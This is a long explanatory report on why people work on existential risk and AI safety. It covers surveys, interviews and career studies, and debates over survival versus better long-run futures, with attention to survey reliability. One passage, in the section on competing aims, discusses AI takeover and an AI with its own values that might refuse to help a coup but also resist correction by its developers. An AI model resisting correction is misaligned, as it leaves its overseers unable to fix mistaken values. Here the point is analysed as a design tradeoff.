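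The study is weak evidence about researchers in general. People qualified by the cause they named rather than by their job, so a student or a donor counted as much as a full-time scientist. An expert on nuclear arms control who didn't read effective altruist newsletters would probably never have seen the invitation. A safety engineer who did see it but cared more about global poverty would have been excluded.

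The question also distinguishes only some of the motives. The four people who thought the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction was greater may well have been thinking mainly of people alive today. The other 24 must have cared about something beyond the death toll, but that could have been a vast future or just a few more centuries of art and family life. Someone can also believe that extinction would be uniquely bad but do this work because the problems are interesting.

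### What do effective altruists believe about the far future?

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, about 1,850 members of the movement answered questions about which causes it should prioritise. About 70 per cent rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, including 35 per cent who rated it as a top priority. Global health and poverty was about as popular.

Respondents also rated their agreement with the claim that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was neutral, but respondents were split between a group that agreed and a group that disagreed. The claim is a strong form of longtermism, so someone who considers the far future very important, but no more important than present suffering, would have had good reason to disagree.

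In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed with the same statement and 37 per cent disagreed. The average level of agreement was slightly lower in 2024. If around 46 per cent still agreed, then at least 24 per cent of respondents (70 minus 46) considered AI risk a high priority without agreeing that the far future matters most. That is about a third of those who gave AI risk a high priority. The true share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that everyone who agreed with the statement also gave AI risk a high priority.

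Wording may matter a lot here. In 2020, 68.5 per cent of respondents agreed with a different statement of longtermism, and 17.7 per cent disagreed. These figures therefore don't show that a third of the movement's longtermists changed their minds in two years.

People who agreed with the statement tended to give higher priority to AI risk and lower priority to global health and climate change, as did people who were willing to support projects with a small chance of a very large benefit. But support for biosecurity and nuclear security had little connection with any of these ideas. So even within effective altruism, wanting more work on pandemics is a poor guide to whether someone is a longtermist.

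The 2024 survey also asked how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents gave about 35 per cent to longtermist causes, 37 per cent to near-term causes that help people and 24 per cent to near-term causes that help animals. People who considered themselves highly engaged in the movement gave more to longtermist causes than the less engaged did, 39 per cent against 30. (Whether highly engaged effective altruists are nonetheless lukewarm about longtermism is the subject of a dispute over a survey by the company AE Studio, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.)

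These figures are a poor measure of motives because the full name of the longtermist category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Suppose a respondent expects AI to kill everyone within ten years and gives no weight to people who haven't been born. If she follows the label and puts her money for AI risk in the longtermist category, she will look like a longtermist even though her reason fits the near-term category.

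A reader of the results raised this problem, and one of the survey's organisers replied that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as others did. But they might also have done so if they were just going by the category's label. The organiser made a better point that people who explicitly agreed that the far future matters most were more likely to prioritise AI risk. This is good evidence that longtermist beliefs and support for AI safety go together in the movement, although it doesn't show how many supporters hold those beliefs.

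### Does concern for future people lead to these careers?

If concern for the far future draws people into existential risk work, young people with that concern should find the work more attractive than others do. Law, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers*, tested this with students at four American universities. They write that no earlier research had directly examined the link between this concern and careers meant to benefit the far future.

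The students rated statements about the moral importance of future generations from 0 to 100, separately for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Law and colleagues looked for students whose ratings were at least 75 for people 1,000 years away and no lower for people further off. Of the 970 students in the final sample, 200 met this standard. All the students then rated their interest in eight kinds of work on the same scale.

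| Field | Students with high and equal concern for future people | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparation | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| Climate change | 39.1 | 29.8 |
| AI safety and policy | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| Nuclear security | 23.8 | 21.1 |

The differences for biosecurity and climate change were statistically significant, but those for AI safety and nuclear security were not. Law and colleagues suspect that AI safety and nuclear security make people think of fear and doom rather than a chance to do good, though they did not test this. Even the students with high concern for people a million years from now were more interested in global health (51.9) and teaching (48.5) than in any of the four fields in the table.

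This is almost the reverse of the pattern among effective altruists, whose beliefs about the far future correlate with support for work on AI but have little relation to support for biosecurity. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. One possible explanation is that effective altruists have read arguments that AI will determine the future of humanity, and most students have not. If so, concern for the far future leads people to AI safety mainly when they have read an argument connecting the two.

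Law and colleagues also found reason to be careful with people's accounts of their own work. In a sample of 750 working adults, those with high and equal concern for future people rated their jobs as more in line with longtermism than others did (51 against 41 out of 100). But when strangers and an AI model, GPT-4o, rated descriptions of the same jobs, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. People who care about the future may choose jobs that help it in ways a short description doesn't capture, or they may just like to think of their jobs that way. Either could be true of a biosecurity researcher who says in a survey that the work is for future generations.

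In a third study, half of 816 adults did a thought exercise about preventing harm to people in the future, adapted from a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Their sense of obligation to future generations averaged 55 out of 100, compared with 41 for the others, but they were no more likely to choose free career resources from 80,000 Hours. That choice is a very rough measure of career plans, so the study doesn't rule out that longer exposure to these ideas changes what people do.

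### What do researchers say in interviews?

Several surveys and interview projects have come close to asking researchers about their motives. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, Rose (2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*) asked respondents what had been important in their "journey towards longtermist priority work", which took the longtermist label for granted. Rose classified their other work as longtermist or not by personally assessing what motivated them.

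*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what might go wrong, which research would reduce existential risk the most and what mistakes the community had made. These questions are about how to prevent a catastrophe, so an expert could answer all of them without saying whether people alive today or future generations matter more to them.

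In an August 2023 forum discussion, *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, someone asked how many people are very worried about AI without being longtermists. Two commenters gave their impressions, but neither had data. One thought that a reasonable number of people in longtermist social circles give less weight to well-being the later it occurs, which would make the far future count for little. The other expected people with high estimates of AI risk to take abstract arguments such as longtermism more seriously.

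The most detailed interviews about motives were with people who signed a public letter. The Future of Life Institute published the letter in March 2023, calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and warning of the loss of human control. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

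Almost none of the signatories had much hope for a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, push governments to act or make the public pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, job losses, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies.

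A few did share the letter's concern about existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. But his position isn't evidence that he was motivated by the far future, since extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. They wrote mainly to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to early signatories from MIT, and only about a quarter of them contributed. Most of these people were academics and technologists who specialised in fields other than existential risk. The questionnaire also had no question about future generations. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that we can't reliably infer people's reasons from their signing a warning about catastrophe. The same caution applies to the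 AI company staff who signed the July 2026 statement.

Researchers have studied interest and career as motives more among people whose work might create the risks. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, describe 15 long interviews with researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Many were driven mainly by curiosity. One senior AI researcher found policy questions "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about them. Another complained that colleagues enjoyed discovery so much that they would always find a reason to continue, whatever the danger.

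Several interviewees did care about catastrophic risks, and they tended to see themselves as exceptions among their colleagues. One microbiologist had moved into policy full-time. Nathan and Hyams chose their interviewees for variety rather than to represent a profession, and four fifths of them worked in the United States. Safety researchers often have the same training as these scientists, so curiosity probably motivates many of them too, but the interviews can't show how much.

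In more recent interviews, researchers at leading AI companies also expressed a mixture of motives. The journalist Jasmine Sun spoke with them at length off the record, and Qureshi summarises her work. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and others think its development is inevitable. Some fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believe they are building a worthy successor to the human species. The hope for a worthy successor concerns the very far future, but it might lead someone to accept human extinction rather than work to prevent it.

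Other scholars have studied where people learn to connect moral reasons with this work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They examined career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. According to a project description from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

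This would help to explain why longtermism and concern about AI go together among effective altruists but not among ordinary students. Someone who reads the forums and takes the career advice meets the moral case for the far future alongside forecasts about AI, and may come to accept both around the same time. They might later name the far future as their reason for taking a job in AI safety, even if the forecasts, the advice and the people they met influenced them as much.

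## How do they combine preventing catastrophe with aims for the long-run future?

Leading writers on existential risk have usually treated survival as the first step towards a good long-run future, and left later generations to decide what it should be like. Since 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and others have argued that improving the future may matter as much as surviving. Other writers think most of the work can be justified without appealing to the far future, because it would protect people alive today at a reasonable cost. A few authors developed these positions, and no survey seems to have counted how many of their colleagues accept each one.

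### Safety first

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known argument. With very advanced technology, a huge number of people could live happy lives around other stars, so each year of delay in settling space means that many lives worth living never happen. Bostrom still concludes that standard utilitarians should focus on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible, because what matters most to them is that humanity settles space eventually.

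Even a long delay in settling space would be short compared with the future. Suppose a civilisation spread across many galaxies could last a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of at least 10 million years, and a ten-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by one in 100 million.

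This argument assumes it is a loss if happy people never come into existence. Bostrom accepted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people already alive, since in a long delay many of them would die before any technology could greatly extend their lives. Such a person would still want to prevent extinction, but would not wait millions of years for a slightly better chance of preventing it.

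Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* notes, he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians. (Forethought is the research organisation where MacAskill works.) He was more cautious about morality in general. In a passage that Toby Tremlett of the Effective Altruism Forum quotes in *Announcing*, Bostrom calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing disaster.

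In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also puts safety first, but says more about what should follow. He argues that humanity should begin by reaching "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It could then take as long as it needed for a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which makes safety urgent on his view.

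People with very different ideals can support Ord's first stage, since they all need humanity to keep its options open. Some supporters may not care about the later stages at all. Ord also gives reasons for preventing catastrophe that don't rely on a vast future, such as the harm to people alive today and what we owe to the generations who built civilisation.

The plan depends on the survivors being free and willing to reflect. A world government might keep the risk of extinction close to zero but forbid any discussion of how to live. Ord would call this an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential, even if everyone survived.

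### Is survival enough?

MacAskill set out the case for doing more in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first of a series of essays. "Surviving" means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "flourishing" means getting a better future if we do avoid them. MacAskill puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark of priority". (This is the better futures work that leaders at the 2026 summit wanted to expand.)

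The argument rests on a simple model:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to a future so good that we should expect only a one in 10,000 chance of anything better. It defines survival as getting through this century without something that makes it nearly certain the future will be worth less than 0.001.

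Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the value of the future if we survive is 0.2. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Raising the chance of survival to 81 per cent would increase the expected value to 0.81 × 0.2, or 0.162, a gain of 0.002. Raising the value of the future from 0.2 to 0.21 instead would increase the expected value to 0.8 × 0.21, or 0.168, a gain of 0.008, which is four times as large.

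That ratio is just the chance of survival divided by the value, so different starting numbers can reverse the result.

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from one more percentage point of survival | Gain from adding 0.01 to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The top row uses figures close to MacAskill's own views in *Better Futures* (2025). On those figures, guaranteeing survival would add 0.02 to the expected value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Nobody knows how to do either, so the comparison shows how much room for improvement there is rather than what a donor could achieve.

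### Which assumptions matter most?

The most important assumption is that the future will probably fall far short of the best possible one even if we survive. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that Bostrom's rule depends on the opposite assumption. The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or close to the best, because then avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters. They think many futures could lie in between. Early decisions, such as which values to build into advanced AI or how to design the first global institutions, might make a surviving civilisation permanently better or worse.

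MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island that may be small and far away, and that the crew may not be steering towards. One reason the island may be small is that a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as how people treat animals and digital minds, how they use the resources of space, and whether they understand what makes a life go well. A civilisation that got 70 per cent of the way on each of five such factors would achieve only about 17 per cent of the possible value.

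Many people would disagree. Someone might think that a peaceful and prosperous world lasting millions of years would be 90 per cent as good as possible, even if it never settled another star. The third row of the table uses that person's numbers, and survival comes out slightly ahead. MacAskill argues that such a world could be wonderful by our standards and still achieve only a tiny part of what is possible. Whether he is right depends largely on whether value keeps growing with the number of happy lives, which moral philosophers have argued about for decades.

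The result also depends on survival being likely. The most pessimistic respondents at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70 per cent or more. If that leaves a 30 per cent chance of survival, they would have to value a surviving future below 0.3 for improving it to do more good than an equal increase in the chance of survival.

Multiplying the two averages can also mislead, because the worlds at most risk may not have futures of average value. Forethought gives an invented example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 0.01. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average value is 0.1. But 19 out of 20 catastrophes would happen in badly run worlds, so someone who prevents a catastrophe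 has probably saved a badly run world. The expected value of the future they have saved is 0.019, about a fifth of the average.

This favours work on flourishing, but the opposite effect is also possible. For example, if AI could become very capable with little computing power, an AI takeover would be more likely, but a future that avoided one could also achieve more. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but accepts that this is debatable.

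The model also assumes that the future is good on balance. If the future's expected value were negative, making survival more likely would make things worse, and the sensible aim would be to improve the future or prevent suffering in it. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) makes the less extreme claim that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad overall. Under a strong form of this ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than donating to some global health charities.

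Finally, the model counts only what happens after 2100, so it leaves out the deaths of eight billion people, which many see as the main reason to prevent extinction. A longtermist may think this omission hardly matters, because nearly all the value lies later.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes an irreparably flawed future, even if humanity survives. A future permanently stuck at a tenth of its possible value might well qualify, in which case much of the work that MacAskill calls flourishing would reduce existential risk in Bostrom's sense. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists a post, "Moral error as an existential risk", in which MacAskill used this wider sense.

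### Can anyone improve the far future?

MacAskill calls doubts about feasibility the strongest argument against the better futures view. These doubts are also why he isn't confident that work on flourishing should take priority over work on survival.

A single foundation or government can stockpile masks, build shelters or pay for research on making AI safe. But rights for digital minds and rules for settling space would probably need laws, perhaps international ones, so people with other interests would have to agree. Some may resist. For example, a company that profits from AI systems would have a reason to oppose giving those systems rights, even if the systems deserved them.

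Another problem is that work on better futures might not pay off before superintelligence arrives, as Forethought acknowledges. AI safety took many years to develop as a field. Work on questions that come up only later, such as how to govern distant space, may also prove irrelevant, and AI systems could do much of it better and faster by then.

Extinction is permanent, but even a successful reform might not last, because later generations can abolish institutions and abandon values. In the example with a value of 0.2, the improvement was worth four times as much as an extra percentage point of survival. If it had only a one in ten chance of lasting, its expected gain would fall from 0.008 to 0.0008, below the 0.002 from survival. It would need at least a one in four chance of lasting to do as much good. MacAskill replies that some decisions this century may be very hard to reverse, because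 advanced AI could let a group enforce its rules indefinitely. How much work on better futures can achieve therefore depends a great deal on whether such a "lock-in" is likely.

Forethought is also optimistic because it thinks problems with any plausible plan of attack rarely differ by more than about a hundredfold in how easy they are to make progress on. But a hundredfold difference would outweigh a fourfold or even 36-fold advantage. The argument therefore also depends on better futures work being much more neglected than work on survival. Forethought's rough guess is that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected.

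That is probably right about some topics, since very few people study how to allocate resources outside the solar system. It is less convincing for flourishing as a whole, because democracy campaigners and many others are trying to improve society in ways that might last. Forethought answers that a large field can still contain neglected problems. Many people worry about autocracy, for instance, but few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups.

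### Do they need the far future at all?

In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), Seth Baum examined which measures against catastrophe depend on people wanting to help the far future, since many people are not motivated to do so. Many of the threats could arrive soon, so preventing them may help people alive today. Many measures also have other benefits. A hospital that prepares for an extreme pandemic will cope better with an ordinary one, and insulating a roof saves money as well as reducing emissions. Baum concluded that one or both of these reasons could justify most measures, covering most of the total threat, but that some measures make sense only for the sake of the far future.

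Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Governments already decide how much to spend on things like road safety by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US government uses a figure of around $10 million per death that a measure is expected to prevent.

If a programme cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a thousand, it would save an expected 340,000 of the roughly 340 million lives in the United States. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion. Forethought makes a similar calculation and concludes that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States could achieve at least this reduction over a decade for less than $400 billion. If so, the benefits would far exceed the cost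 even if nobody cared about future generations or people abroad.

The one-in-a-thousand figure for risk reduction is the weak point, because nobody can measure how much a set of policies reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. At a cost of $400 billion, the programme would still break even if it reduced the risk by one in 8,500, but not if the reduction were only one in 100,000.

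The price per life is also open to question, since governments use it for much smaller risks. At that price, each American would pay $10,000 for the programme, or $40,000 for a family of four, which many families couldn't afford. But the programme's $400 billion cost comes to less than $1,200 per person, so the case for it doesn't depend on valuing each life at the full $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't base their policy on longtermism. If the future could contain 10 trillion people, reducing existential risk by one in a thousand would save 10 billion future lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. This reasoning could justify enormous sacrifices by the present generation, which voters would not accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and be far more likely to win democratic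 support. They recommend that longtermists make this their political goal, so an official or campaigner who talks only about present benefits may still care most about the far future.

Refuges are the clearest case where the long-run argument may still matter. A sealed shelter could let 5,000 people survive a disaster that killed everyone else and then rebuild. If there is a one in a thousand chance that such a disaster happens and the shelter works, the shelter reduces the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the programme above. But it would save only five people in expectation (5,000 × 0.001), compared with about 8 million for the programme. At $10 million per life, saving five people would justify spending only $50 million.

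| | Prevention programme | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved among people now alive | 8 million | 5 |

Someone who values humanity's future for its own sake might think the shelter worth many times that price. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could also consider what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term prospects, which might cover some such measures. The same goes for seed stores, instructions for rebuilding industry and anything else meant mainly to help a few survivors recover. Better futures work on space or digital minds depends even more on the long-run argument, since most of the benefits would come after everyone now alive has died.

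### Where do the aims compete?

Many measures serve both aims. Preventing a war between great powers would save lives now and might also leave the world more cooperative. The two aims conflict most clearly when a measure makes survival more likely but the future worse.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but also lock in authoritarian control, reducing the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. Someone whose only aim was to prevent extinction would support it. But if a future in which civilisation survives without this government has a value of 1, expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so the government does more harm than good.

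This result depends on the risk being small. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the expected value would be 0.90 without the government and 0.95 with it. The break-even point is a risk of 5 per cent. Two people with identical values could therefore disagree about a world government because one thinks extinction is more likely. Bostrom might also reject this government, since permanent authoritarian control could be an existential catastrophe if it caused a drastic enough loss of value.

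A similar choice arises with advanced AI. A system that always accepts correction from its operators is less likely to take over the world, but it would also obey operators who wanted to do so themselves. MacAskill would like AI systems to also have good values of their own and be able to reflect on them. Such a system might refuse to help with a coup. But it might also resist correction if its developers had mistakenly given it the wrong values, so a measure against human takeover could increase the danger from AI.

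The aims also compete for money and people. A foundation that pays a lawyer to draft rules for settling space can't spend the same money on developing better protective equipment for hospital staff. MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls "viatopia" rather than a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state of society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would have very low existential risk, room for many moral views and careful collective decisions. Ord's long reflection is one version of it. Most of this proposal is compatible with putting safety first, but MacAskill would start working now on the quality of collective decisions.

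### The 2025 debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held Existential Choices Debate Week. Users voted, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, on whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to increase the value of futures where we survive, and they could explain their votes. The question was about where an additional person or donation would do more good, so voters had to consider feasibility as well as importance.

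Several people who leaned towards preventing extinction did so because they doubted anyone could improve the far future. One user commented in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) that making good futures better was probably more important but much harder. Tremlett, who organised the event, was also uneasy about shaping the future in more detail, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today.

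On the other side, some users feared that the future would contain enormous suffering, especially if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Others thought plenty of people already had reason to worry about extinction. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no value in making sure that future beings exist for their own sake. On that view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if we survive, far more future beings could be better or worse off, so St Jules gave priority to them, without sharing Bostrom's hope of filling the future with happy people.

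The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image without giving the figures in its text. An average would be hard to interpret anyway, because voters disagreed about what the question meant. "Our" in the question referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI systems. MacAskill pointed out during the week that human extinction therefore differs from total extinction. If AI systems killed every human and then built a lasting civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would still exist.

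Much AI safety work would then fall on the unexpected side of the debate, because preventing a takeover by AI systems would mostly count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, even if the takeover would have killed everyone. MacAskill expected few voters who properly understood the question to favour preventing extinction. He suggested replacing the two options with four: making sure intelligent life from Earth has a future, improving futures that humans control, improving futures that AI systems control, and making human control more likely.

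Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, voted in line with this reading. He thought that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but that reducing it was almost entirely a way of increasing the value of the future. He thought the risk of literal extinction of all intelligent life came mostly from future wars. Another user disliked the definition so much that he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Two people with the same worry about AI could therefore vote at opposite ends of the scale.

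Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by AI systems with no conscious experience would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before agreeing on what extinction meant. MacAskill's essays, published five months later, divide the cases differently than the debate did.

| Outcome | Extinction in the debate? | Failure to survive, by the essays' formal definition? |
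|---|---|---|
| A disaster permanently ends all intelligent life from Earth | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems kill all humans and build a civilisation of almost no value | Disputed | Yes |
| AI systems kill all humans, then live good lives themselves | No | No |
| Humans survive under a permanent dictatorship | No | Only if the future is worth almost nothing |

The second row matters most in practice, because it describes what many AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. The essays classify this work as survival, and Forethought explicitly declines to reclassify it to win the argument, so MacAskill's case for better futures doesn't rely on his point in the debate. Anyone who quotes a researcher's support for "improving the future" therefore needs to check which definition the researcher had in mind.

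Some users thought the exercise was a mistake. jackva, a regular contributor, argued that few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate most people who are trying to do good. In a short post collected in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, another contributor thought that work serving both aims would improve the future more than work aimed only at improving it. This is a good reason not to sort every AI safety project into one category. The choice is harder to avoid for a shelter or for rules on settling space, because each mostly serves one aim. The forum returned to the subject in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question Moorhouse about the essays.

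## How far can the surveys and affiliation records be trusted?

The surveys are fairly good evidence of what their respondents think, but poor evidence of how common those views are among everyone who works on existential risk. Affiliation records show where people work, but not why they chose the work. Larger samples would only partly solve these problems, because nobody has a complete list of the people in the field.

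### How much could the missing answers change?

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey went to about 117 specialists in AI risk, and 44 answered. Suppose half of the 44 hold some view. If none of the other 73 hold it, the share in the whole group is 22 out of 117, or 19 per cent. If all 73 hold it, the share is 95 out of 117, or 81 per cent. The answers alone can't show where in this range the true share lies, because those who answered may differ from those who didn't, a problem called non-response bias.

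The width of the range always equals the share of people who didn't answer. This table shows the same calculation for other surveys, again assuming that half of the respondents hold a given view.

| Survey | Share who replied | Possible share in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 90% | 45–55% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 38% | 19–81% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | 8–92% |
| Field, 2025 | 10% | 5–95% |
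| University College London, 2025 | 4% | 2–98% |

These are worst cases, and sometimes there is evidence that the truth is less extreme. AI Impacts sent AI authors an invitation that mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks. It offered them $50 each, after a pilot in which people offered the money replied much more often than people who were not. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, reports that only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one reached the end. Few people, therefore, can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

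People who worry about AI may still have been keener to take part. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else (21 per cent against 14 per cent, for example), the true share would be 29 per cent. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17 per cent. A threefold difference seems too large given how vague the invitation was. Even women, whose response rate was notably low, replied at about two thirds of the average rate. Researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought also had the same median estimate as the whole sample, 5 per cent.

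That comparison shows that enthusiasts did not produce the 5 per cent, but it doesn't rule out an effect from sceptics who refused to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did. A tiny informal poll suggested that people's opinions might explain about a tenth of the refusals, a figure AI Impacts thinks is probably too high. That would be 85 of every 1,000 people invited. If all 85 had answered zero, and the other non-respondents had resembled the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was also 5 per cent. The median is therefore more reliable than one would expect from the response rate.

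### Who was on the list?

A high response rate can't make up for a narrow sampling frame, the list or channel from which a study draws its people. Nearly everyone Open Philanthropy invited in 2020 responded, but it had set its advisers a very high standard for recommending anyone. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field.

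AI Impacts had a much broader list, but its choice of venues also left people out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey should have included the leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there may well care more about discrimination or privacy than about extinction. Mitchell also ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and suspected that junior researchers, who get fewer emails, were more likely to reply.

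Surveys of effective altruists have no list to sample from, so their organisers have to advertise for respondents. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a check on the 2020 survey of the movement, compares people who came to the survey through different channels. Of those who came from the Effective Altruism Forum, 57 per cent gave a long-term cause their highest rating, compared with 25 per cent of those who came through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. No more than 37 people came through Giving What We Can, so the 25 per cent is imprecise, but a different mix of channels could clearly have changed the overall result of 51 per cent.

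Reluctant respondents provide another check, because they may have more in common with people who never answer. Of those who did not want to take the next survey, 46 per cent gave a long-term cause their highest rating, compared with 53 per cent of those willing to take both the next survey and follow-up surveys. This suggests that the survey overstated support for long-term causes, but probably only by a few points.

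### How much can a small sample tell us?

Chance affects even a perfectly random sample. Schubert and colleagues found that 24 of 28 people devoted to preventing existential catastrophe, or 86 per cent, thought extinction would be uniquely bad. The usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 24 out of 28, the margin of error is 13 percentage points, which gives a range of 73 to 99 per cent. But this formula works badly for small samples and shares near 100 per cent. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It finds all the true shares that could plausibly have produced 24 out of 28, and gives a range of 69 to 94 per cent. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a range this way for each, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true share.

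The range accounts only for chance, not for any bias from recruiting all 28 people through a newsletter and a few social media groups. Recruiting 2,800 people the same way would shrink the margin of error to just over one point, but the result could still be far from the true figure for the field.

Even a survey with a reasonably large sample can have very small subgroups. Field's survey had 111 respondents, but the safety researchers' average answers seem to come from just seven people, because they are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 4.29 is 30/7). If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the group's average would have risen from 1.6 to 2.1.

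The field's small size also means that a survey needs fewer people to be precise. Estimating a share to within five percentage points takes about 385 people in a very large population. For the roughly 160 people who work full-time on biological threats to human survival, 113 chosen at random would be enough if they all replied.

### Do specialists worry more because they know more?

People who think a risk is negligible seldom spend their careers on it. This can make specialists' estimates too high even if every one of them reasons well. Suppose 1,000 scientists assess a danger whose true probability is 5 per cent. The evidence is ambiguous, so their estimates differ, and those with higher estimates are more likely to enter the field.

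| Estimate of the risk | Scientists | Number who enter the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 25% | 100 | 30 |

The average estimate of all 1,000 scientists is correct, at 5 per cent. But the 50 who become specialists average 17 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. The gap grows if specialists who become less worried leave for other work.

Selection can also make risk estimates too low. People who choose to build AI systems probably expect more good from them than other people do, so a survey of AI researchers isn't a neutral standard for judging safety specialists' estimates.

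Specialists may also be more worried because they know more, just as an engineer who has seen the cracks in a bridge may fear it more than drivers do. Field found a link between worry and familiarity with AI safety, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking students for their estimates before they choose a career and again some years later. If future specialists were already more worried than their classmates, that would suggest selection. If their estimates rose only after they entered the field, they might have learned something or adopted their new colleagues' views. A lottery for places on an oversubscribed course would be a better test of the training's effect, because the winners and losers would, on average, have been equally worried beforehand.

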